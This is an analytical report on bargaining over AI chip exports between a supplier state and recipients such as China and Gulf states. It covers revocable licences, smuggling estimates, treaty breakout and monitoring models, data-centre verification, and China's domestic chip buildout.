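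**Renewable chip licences** would give the supplier the most control over chips it has already delivered. Each chip would hold a digital certificate that an authority renews from time to time. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. In one design Ansari describes, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary security hardware, but a licence that can withstand a government with physical access to the chip needs more research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely. A deal signed now therefore could not depend on such licences before about 2032. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states would refuse to give one government that much power over them.

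### The trade-off between the two promises

Revocable access makes the recipient's promise easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier for the supplier to break its own. In the example, suppose the recipient receives 6 a year while the agreement is in force and the supplier receives 3. If the recipient leaves, it could get 3 if it rents all its chips, plus 1 for each quarter of the chips it owns, up to 7 if it owns them all. The supplier has no alternative of its own, but it can threaten to end the deal unless the recipient accepts worse terms. In the worst case for the recipient, the supplier can make a believable final offer that gives the recipient no more than it could get by leaving.

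| Share of chips the recipient owns | Recipient could get by leaving | Recipient's gain from breaking the deal | Supplier's gain from a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Half | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 7 | 1 | −1 |

Without deposits, the recipient must own exactly three quarters of its chips for neither side to be tempted to break the deal. If each state would forfeit a deposit of 1 for breaking it, any share from half upwards works. If the supplier would forfeit 3, the recipient could safely rent all its chips, provided both sides trust whoever decides when a deposit is lost.

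The first row may understate the danger of renting. It assumes that the recipient can still get 3 from weaker chips elsewhere, but a state that has relied on American clouds for years may have dropped its other suppliers. If its fallback is worth 0, the supplier gains 6 from a final offer.

A state that rents all its compute also can't credibly threaten to race, because it would lose that compute just when it needed it to compete. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader keeps sharing technology because the laggard would otherwise compete again. If China rented all its compute, it would therefore give up one of its best ways of holding the supplier to the deal.

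Taking the off-switch away from the supplier could reduce the trade-off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that enforce rules no single state can rewrite. For example, the chips might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. Neither side could abandon the rules overnight, but states that make their own chips could still leave gradually by producing ordinary ones, which others would have time to notice. The rules would therefore bind a recipient with no chip industry more tightly than they bind the supplier.

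Governments could also commit their chips to shared rules for a fixed period. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests renewing these commitments well before they expire. If two states made two-year commitments and renewed them every year, a state that failed to renew would give the other a year's warning.

These proposals are a long way from use. Ansari rates shared control over large training runs as speculative, since no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens if a government whose consent is needed doesn't respond. Rules built into chips protect a recipient from losing the compute it has, but they can't make a supplier deliver the next generation of chips, so the recipient may still fall behind.

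### How often buyers break the rules now

Smuggling gives some idea of how well restrictions hold when the supplier cannot take chips back. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, based on two methods. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000, and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second estimates the number of black-market sellers and how much each sold, which gives about 700,000.

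By this estimate, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because tighter American controls made it more profitable. The biggest uncertainty is how much goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted compute, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

Negotiators need to know what share of chips buyers divert as well as the total number, and the best clue to that share comes from a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 37% missing. Nobody has proved that the missing processors went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed attracted attention because something looked wrong, so the typical buyer is probably more honest.

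Even a much lower rate could make a restriction not worth buying. In the earlier comparison with an unrestricted sale, the supplier gave up a payment of 4.5 for a restriction worth 5. If the restriction loses value in proportion to the chips that leak, the supplier would prefer the money once more than 10% of them leak.

China's government never agreed to the American controls, and selling smuggled chips is legal in China. The figures therefore show how companies and middlemen behave when the recipient government does not want to stop them. A government that had signed a deal and could lose its chip supply would have more reason to police its companies. It might still do little if the resale trade was profitable and the supplier seldom noticed.

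Until the rule of November 2026, renting computing power abroad was generally a legal way for Chinese companies to get around the controls. Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). TechSpot also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance moved some training of their latest models to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia after Washington tightened controls in April 2025. The scale of this renting is hard to measure, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

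Washington can still restrict rented compute by putting pressure on the data centres, as the new rule does, but it can't restrict smuggled chips this way. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow, and that once AI chips have spread widely, their spread may be effectively irreversible. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips before it arrives, so a supplier that plans to ask for tougher restrictions later should expect recipients to buy as many chips as they can now.

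## Catching a breach in time to answer it

A state can also use chips it legitimately owns to break an agreement, by secretly training a more powerful model than the agreement allows. A *breakout* is a secret or sudden advance in breach of an agreement, meant to succeed before others respond. The *response window* is the time from the start of a breakout until a response can no longer prevent the damage, so inspectors need to find the breach before the window closes.

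*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two states that agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. The leader has the more capable AI, and the follower is some months behind. In a chip deal, the supplier would usually be the leader and the recipient the follower. If the follower breaks the agreement, the leader has to notice and restart its own development before the follower overtakes it.

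### How quickly a follower catches up

The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the follower runs out of things to copy. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

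months. G is the gap in capability, a is how much of it the follower's own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

If the leader halts, a follower that copies nothing needs exactly as long as its lag to catch up, so one that is six months behind takes six months. A follower that gets 80% of its initial progress from diffusion needs about twice its lag, because it has to do the last part of the work itself. In Gan's main example, where research also speeds up as compute grows and as AI helps with the research, a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion would catch up in 12 months.

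### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

Gan gives both states the same payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| This state breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| This state stays paused while the other races | 0.6 |

These figures follow from assuming that survival is worth 1 to each state and control over AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The payoff when both pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

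Without monitoring, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect an ongoing breach. If detections happen at random, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A state that is caught gets 1.0, because the other restarts its programme. That threat is credible, since racing pays the other state 1.0 and staying paused pays only 0.6. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

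2.5 ≥ 1.0 + e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0)

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

Monitoring costs each state 27m. A state gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement and will not spend more than that on inspections, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The two limits meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With any shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

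With the 12-month window at the start of the pause, an m of only 0.0319 would deter a breakout, even though inspectors would catch just 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough because the cheater loses 1.5 if a breakout fails and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds. But many governments would want better odds against a rival whose motives they can only guess. Even the most monitoring that both states would pay for would catch only 49% of breakouts in time.

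### Why the window shrinks

Both states keep acquiring chips during the pause. In the example, their compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than the world's total has grown since 2022. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same model but has more chips, so it catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it |
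|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. By month 18.9, they must discover a breach within 6.89 months to leave time for a response. After that, both states would rather race than pay for the necessary monitoring. That point comes well before the end of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the research group AI Futures Project.

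At half the monitoring cost, the agreement can last until month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so a breakout that began after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the leader restarted. At double the cost, the agreement cannot begin, because it would need a window of almost 14 months. If the leader takes two months to restart after a detection, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

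Both states can also extend the agreement by doing the same safety research and letting inspectors verify it. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the risk during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, the shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

### When chips are the payment

The window would stop shrinking if neither state's compute grew. A supplier that gives chips in exchange for restraint shortens the window, because the recipient can then break out faster. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months through its own research alone, and sooner with any diffusion. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two states would accept.

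The difference between 12 months and 4.4 is not only due to chips, since the follower in the main example relies mostly on copying. Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing isolates the effect of compute. If such a follower is six months behind, its catch-up time at the start of the pause is:

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time, months | Can an agreement start? |
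|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 8.0 | Yes |
| One half | 6.0 | No |
| Equal | 4.4 | No |

A recipient with a quarter of the supplier's compute could enter the agreement, but a payment that doubled its compute would leave too little time to respond to a breakout.

Chip access might also make the recipient less willing to cheat, depending on whether it can keep the chips after cheating. Gan's game has no such transfer, but one is easy to add. Suppose chip access adds 0.5 to the recipient's payoff and barely lowers the supplier's. If the recipient keeps the chips whatever happens, all its payoffs rise by 0.5 and the shortest workable window is still 6.89 months. If it loses the benefit when caught, the shortest workable window falls to 5.4 months. An agreement with a recipient that has half the supplier's compute can then start, but it lasts only about two months before growing compute makes the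 window too short again.

A supplier therefore has a further reason to prefer revocable access. Chips shorten the window only if the recipient can use them in a breakout, which is harder with rented capacity or inside a closely inspected data centre. The supplier can also protect its research better, so the recipient has less to copy. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months.

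### How far to trust the dates

Gan's values for survival and control aren't based on evidence, and modest changes to them move the dates a lot. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. Gan also assumes that the leader's own window for a secret breakout stays at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

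The catastrophe risks in the payoffs are lower than in Gan's simulation of AI development, where a race has an 80% risk of catastrophe. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart after a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly and before the window becomes too short.

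The game covers a single review period, in which each state decides once whether to cheat and inspectors never raise a false alarm. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, and false alarms could make it harder. The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. Growing compute shortened the time to respond in every variation Gan tried that had a response window, but the specific numbers of months are only illustrative.

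### Whether the leader would sign

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contains a simpler treaty game, which leaves out the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. Each state gets 1 while the agreement lasts and nothing if it loses a race or a catastrophe occurs. It keeps to the agreement if

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

where U is the value of winning, p is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, cheating pays only when q is above 74%. Fast detection keeps q closer to 50%.

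The same condition determines whether a state joins, with q as its chance of winning without an agreement. A leader with an 80% chance would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would narrowly refuse. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the follower offered concessions worth at least 0.08. The follower would get only 0.27 from a race, so it gains 0.73 by signing. With these numbers, a recipient would accept a halt that binds both states without being given chips, and any concessions needed to reach a deal would come from the recipient.

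The two models differ on whether greater danger makes an agreement more stable. In the hardware-guarantee game, a higher risk of catastrophe always does, because a detected breach automatically starts a race that neither side wants. In Gan's model, the betrayed state chooses whether to race, and it may stay paused if a race is too dangerous. The hardware-guarantee game rules this out partly by treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. Its designers concede that this assumption is unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI.

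*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is so dangerous that neither state would cheat if it expected the other to comply. Monitoring would then only have to reassure each state that the other is complying, not deter cheating, so fairly weak monitoring could be enough. This depends on both governments believing that a secret lead would probably end badly for them too. A supplier cannot easily check whether they believe this, so designing the monitoring around it would be risky.

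### What inspections reveal

Gan treats monitoring as an expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the budget for inspectors is usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race. The bigger problem is that an inspection thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also show its rival where to attack or which weaknesses to exploit.

In their model, monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

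Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled his personal security, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington mostly took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was still hiding something. A supplier could make the same mistake about a recipient that keeps inspectors out of a data centre.

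Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could count battleships in a dockyard, but telling military from civilian aviation required inspections on the ground. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but as with an aircraft factory, it is hard to tell from outside whether its work is civilian or military.

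In Gan's example, the secrets a state loses through monitoring could easily matter more than the money it spends. If either state valued those secrets as highly as that money, its total cost would double and the agreement could never start.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in AI data centres might learn about the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. A recipient that uses only imported chips has fewer hardware secrets to protect from the supplier. China has more to protect, because inspectors could also learn about Chinese-made chips.

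Separating civilian and military computing would reduce what inspectors can see. *The Manhattan Trap* recommends keeping frontier training clusters apart from those that run military AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would also put AI data centres in separate buildings from other data centres. Separation should be easier for a recipient that has yet to build data centres for its imported chips than for a state whose army already shares its data centres.

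### Checking compliance without seeing the data

Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1980s to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, but a factory might make both banned and permitted types. American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit such limited inspections with making the treaty acceptable.

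Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something comparable for data centres. It would work in four steps:

- Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world turn the passing data into hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints.
- The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data.
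- The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
- The facility checks that the data match the work the operator declared, without showing them to the inspector.

The operator can use passive optical splitters to watch everything that goes to the inspector, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

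This would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it would not stop the work. Someone still has to guard the building against hidden cables and transmitters. The secure facility also has to repeat AI computations precisely, which remains difficult. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent methods, so that a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.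 Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering afterwards, much as nuclear inspectors' seals do, so complete tamper-proofing may not be necessary. But this helps only if inspectors check the hardware often enough to find tampering while there is still time to respond. They have to visit more often as that time shrinks.

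None of these checks on known data centres can find a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI needs less compute. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are in China, enough to fill 66 sites of that size. A supplier can track the new chips it sells, so the greatest uncertainty is about chips the recipient already has when the agreement begins.

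If inspectors cannot tell what a known data centre is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to turn its chips off and keep checking that they stay off. This is much easier to verify, but it undermines a bargain that offers chips in return for accepting restrictions, since a recipient gains little from chips it is not allowed to use.

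## When pressure leads the recipient to build its own chips

A recipient that expects harsh terms can strengthen its position before talks begin by learning to make its own chips. *Indigenous buildout* is investment in a domestic chip industry that reduces a state's dependence on foreign suppliers. Buildout can help even a state that keeps using foreign chips, because having an alternative lets it demand more in return for signing an agreement.

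In the original example, the recipient gets 6 and the supplier 3. Suppose the recipient can spend 1 on chip factories that raise its disagreement payoff from 3 to 7. This raises the recipient's share to 8 and leaves the supplier with 1, just as keeping the delivered chips at renewal does. After paying for the factories, the recipient has 7, 1 more than before. The two states together lose 1, because the factories add nothing to the value of the deal.

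The supplier could prevent this by promising the recipient slightly more than 7 before it builds. The recipient would then have no reason to build, and the supplier would keep almost 2 instead of 1. But without the factories, the recipient's disagreement payoff stays at 3. The supplier will then be tempted to go back to offering 6, so a recipient that doubts the promise will build anyway.

The recipient has more reason to build its own chips when the supplier bargains harder. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the recipient gains only half of any rise in its disagreement payoff, so it would spend up to 2 to raise that payoff by 4. If the supplier instead makes a final offer that leaves the recipient with only its disagreement payoff, the recipient gains the full 4 and would spend up to 4.

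The recipient will also spend less if the factories take a long time to build. Suppose the two states bargain every year, and the factories would raise the recipient's yearly share from 6 to 8 once they are ready. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recipient would spend up to about 16 on factories that take two years, but only about 7 on factories that take ten. Controls on chipmaking equipment protect the supplier's leverage partly by lengthening this delay.

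### Why a country might cut itself off

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a world in which many countries face this choice at once. Their main example is financial services, because a payment system becomes more useful as more people join it. A hegemon sells such a service worldwide. Every other country also has a home alternative, which works better the more its own firms use it. The model has three stages:

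- Each government taxes or subsidises its firms' use of the two services.
- The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer and threatens to cut it off.
- Firms accept or refuse, and then produce.

The hegemon charges each firm everything that access is worth beyond what the firm could earn with the home alternative. A country therefore keeps only the value of its home alternative, however useful the foreign service is. Using the foreign service makes that alternative worse by taking business away from it, so each government's best policy is to ban the foreign service completely and subsidise the home one. The subsidy is a fraction ξ/(1 + ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how strongly the home alternative improves with use. If ξ is 0.25, the government pays 20% of the price.

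The hegemon ends up with no foreign customers and no power over anyone. Every country would be better off in a world without coercion, even if governments still set their policies separately. Each country that leaves also makes the shared service less useful to the others, which can lead more of them to leave.

The hegemon can do better by limiting its demands. Suppose a country earns 10 with the foreign service and 6 if it relies entirely on its own. If it lets its own service shrink and then loses access to the foreign one, it earns only 4. A hegemon without limits would take 6 and leave the country with 4, so the country does better to cut itself off in advance and earn 6. If the hegemon could commit to taking only 20% of the 10, the country would keep 8 and stay, and the hegemon would get 2 instead of nothing. Any share below 40% would work here. Clayton and colleagues prove that a small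 enough share makes both sides better off. Like Frieden, they see international organisations as one way to make this commitment.

Chips resemble financial services in some ways. Chipmakers improve with practice, and software for a new type of chip improves as more programmers use the chip. A company that buys an Nvidia chip instead of a domestic one therefore slightly slows the domestic industry's progress. The company has no reason to take this into account, but its government does.

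Even so, a complete break is an extreme result. In the general version of the model, a government that cannot affect prices or improve its alternatives should not intervene. A Gulf state is close to this position, since it would have almost no advanced chips if it banned American ones. The model is more relevant to China, which has chip designers and factories to protect.

A government that wants more domestic production can also use a milder measure than a ban. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, proposes requiring importers to hold a certificate for each unit they bring in. Exporters would earn a certificate for each unit they sell abroad, and the government would auction additional certificates. If a country uses 100 units and auctions 30 certificates, its imports can exceed its exports by at most 30, so it has to produce at least 70. This works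 only if domestic firms can make the product, which is doubtful for the most advanced AI chips.

### Why a small alternative matters so much

A country doesn't need to replace the supplier completely to gain a lot of security. In Clayton and colleagues' formula, a cut-off multiplies the cost of imports by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where ω is now the supplier's share of the recipient's imports, and σ again measures how replaceable its products are.

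| Supplier's share of imports | Cost multiplied by (σ = 3) | Cost multiplied by (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

When a seller's share of a buyer's imports rises from 85% to 95%, the damage from a cutoff grows more than when the share rises from 50% to 85%. After a cutoff, the buyer has to get by on what other sellers offer. At a 95% share, those sellers start out providing only 5% of imports, a third of what they provide at 85%.

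Home production helps the recipient in a similar way. If a supplier provides 95% of imports, σ is 6 and the home product is a somewhat worse substitute, a cut-off raises the recipient's overall chip costs by 64% when it makes 10% of its chips at home, and by 24% when it makes half.

Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import. They argue that a rival with a tenth of the market would let a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure without becoming dependent on the rival. Countries could therefore gain a good deal of security by diversifying in a few critical products and leaving most of their trade unchanged.

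The formula assumes that the remaining sellers can supply as much as the buyer wants at the same price. A Gulf state that followed the advice by buying a tenth of its chips from Huawei could not count on buying more from it after an American cut-off, because Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia and has many customers at home. Those purchases would therefore protect the state less than the formula suggests, at least until Huawei has capacity to spare.

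### Controls that are too strict or too lax

A cut-off can also create new suppliers. Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, studies a firm that is the only supplier of an essential input but has weaker potential competitors. While trade is open, the firm can always undercut these competitors, so they never enter the market. But if they are good enough, a customer can get a lower price by threatening to switch to them.

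A government ban on sales forces the customer to find another source. The customer then pays to help a competitor of the original seller improve, and adapts its own production to the competitor's product. When the ban ends, the customer has already paid these costs and has little reason to go back unless the original seller offers a much better price. To prevent this, the government has to keep almost every possible competitor out of the market.

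Park based the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on sales of chipmaking materials to South Korea, which led Korean firms to buy from new suppliers. The model applies less well to the most advanced chips, since it assumes that a competitor can improve as soon as someone pays for the improvement. China cannot build an advanced lithography industry that quickly, but Chinese companies can replace simpler American products sooner. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes this point, citing a warning from CSIS, an American think tank, that Chinese firms' efforts to "design out" American technology could make controls less effective in the longer term.

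Ansari summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon, Oh and colleagues, *Export controls and strategic adaptation in global supply chains* (2026). In the model, very strict controls speed up innovation in the rival state, and very lax ones let buyers keep evading them. The most effective controls lie in between, with well-targeted enforcement and costs that the regulated companies can manage.

A moderately strict control can work better than a leaky or very strict one. Suppose a recipient could build its own chip industry for 10. A leaky control that costs the recipient 3 wouldn't make building worthwhile, but it would also achieve little. A control that costs 15 would make building worthwhile, and the supplier would then lose its leverage. Of the three, a control that costs 9 would do the most damage without leading the recipient to build. But the supplier has to guess the recipient's costs,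 and a recipient that expects stricter controls later may start building while controls are still mild.

### China's chip programme

China's response to Nvidia is a good test of these models because Beijing has turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell, such as the H200s held up in Hong Kong.

Clayton and colleagues describe this conflict between companies and their government. Suppose a Chinese internet company gains 2 by choosing Nvidia's chips over Huawei's, but losing the order sets Huawei back and leaves its other customers worse off by 3. The company would buy from Nvidia even though the government would prefer that it didn't.

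The model also gives Washington a reason to sell. A hegemon may want to keep its exports cheap so that other countries don't develop alternatives, even if it could earn more by raising prices. Clayton and colleagues use Chinese manufactured goods as their example, but the United States could do the same with Nvidia chips. Beijing's import limits suggest that it doesn't intend to let imports keep China from developing its own chips. Chinese regulators have also questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, so dependence may not be Beijing's only concern.

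Turning down these chips means losing compute that domestic producers cannot yet replace. Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, and would need more than four years to catch up even if that percentage doubled every year.

Lithography is one of the main obstacles. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to make the finest features in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Ansari cites one assessment that China is "generations behind" in this kind of lithography, and another that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both could be true, since a company can design a good chip and still be unable to make many of them.

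Memory is another obstacle. When Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China depended on foreign producers such as Samsung, according to Caixin Global's *Four things to know about how the US chip controls will impact* (2024). Stockpiles could soften the effect for a while, but Chinese companies had never mass-produced this memory, and SK Hynix and other early leaders held important patents.

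These obstacles make buildout slower and more expensive but have not stopped it. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes growing factory capacity, wider use of Chinese AI processors and a rising market share for Chinese equipment makers. Ansari sketches scenarios in which control over advanced chipmaking loses much of its force by about 2032 (pessimistic) or about 2036 (optimistic). The dates are rough, but they suggest that an American offer of chips will be worth less to China in ten years than it is now.

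### What controls did to Chinese research

The best evidence that export controls can encourage innovation comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain civilian products with military uses. Washington had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

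Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average. Total imports of these products fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. They patented more in unrelated fields as well as in the restricted technologies.

The effect on the firms' Chinese suppliers is more relevant to chips. Suppliers that had sold the restricted products to affected firms increased their patent applications in those technologies by 361%, from a low base, with no significant rise in other fields. Restricting the firms' imports therefore gave domestic producers customers and a reason to improve the products that Washington wanted to withhold.

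These results warrant caution. Officials dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military or were easy to buy elsewhere, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. Patents also measure effort better than capability, since a firm can patent a new memory design years before it can manufacture it.

Research on the Entity List gives less support to the view that controls backfire. The list names foreign organisations that exporters usually need a licence to supply, including Huawei and SMIC. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial data from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing a firm cut its revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%. Listing did not generally drive firms out of business. The data cannot show whether listed firms moved work to new companies, so the true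 losses may be smaller.

Studies disagree about whether listed firms do more research. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending or research intensity (usually spending as a share of revenue). *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that intensity rose by 16.58% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies, but that innovation output stayed about the same or fell.

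Research intensity, which is research spending as a share of revenue, can rise even when research spending falls. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and spends 10 on research. If listing cuts its revenue to 42 and it halves its research spending to 5, its intensity rises from 10% to about 12%.

Comparisons between listed and unlisted firms can also understate the effect. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that American controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. According to Albertson and colleagues, the same research shows that American suppliers also cut off Chinese customers that were not on any list. If unlisted firms respond by doing more research of their own, a comparison with listed firms will show little difference, even though Chinese research has grown.

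Chinese researchers also have fewer foreign inventions to learn from. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the fields that Washington restricted, compared with other fields.

None of these firm-level studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 AI chip controls. Together, they indicate that controls probably shrink the firms they target and encourage other Chinese firms to replace what the controls block. It is much less clear how quickly this leads to better chips.

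### What China would have built anyway

China wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls. Kranz, citing a 2020 American report, notes China's goal of meeting 70% of its semiconductor demand with domestic production. Comparing Chinese chip output before and after October 2022 would exaggerate the effect of the controls, because some of the growth would have happened anyway.

Still, some of Beijing's plans from before 2022 may have been a response to earlier American controls or to the threat of new ones. Washington had restricted some technology exports to China since at least 2007, and it added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019. A government that expects more pressure has reason to start building its own chips before that pressure arrives.

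The 2022 controls probably changed demand for Chinese chips more than they changed China's ambition to make them. Before the controls, Chinese technology companies could buy better chips from Nvidia, so they had little reason to help a domestic chipmaker fix its problems. Afterwards, Chinese chipmakers had large customers with fewer alternatives. The surge in patents among Chinese suppliers after the 2007 rule fits this explanation.

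Whether a supplier's promise can stop the recipient from building depends on what else the recipient would gain by building. Suppose the factories from the first example also bring military and industrial benefits worth b. Building then leaves the recipient with 7 + b, so the supplier has to promise it slightly more than that and keeps less than 2 − b. If b is above 1, the supplier does better to make no promise, let the recipient build and keep 1. The recipient would then build even if doing so gave it no bargaining advantage, because the other benefits alone exceed the building cost of 1.

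China probably has a lot to gain from its own chip industry, since it wants chips for its armed forces and jobs in an advanced industry. A more reliable American supply might slow its programme slightly but is unlikely to end it. A Gulf state has less to gain from a chip industry and would pay far more to create one from nothing. A believable promise of supply could be enough to keep it from building its own chips or paying for a rival's.

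### Doing more with fewer chips

A recipient can also improve its fallback without building factories by finding ways to use less compute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an argument from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because scarcity forces engineers to use chips more efficiently.

Better algorithms do not automatically weaken the supplier. Suppose a new method doubles what every chip can do and both states adopt it. If this doubles all the values in the first example, the recipient's disagreement payoff rises from 3 to 6 and its share of the deal from 6 to 12. Its gain from signing rises from 3 to 6, so it has more to lose by refusing.

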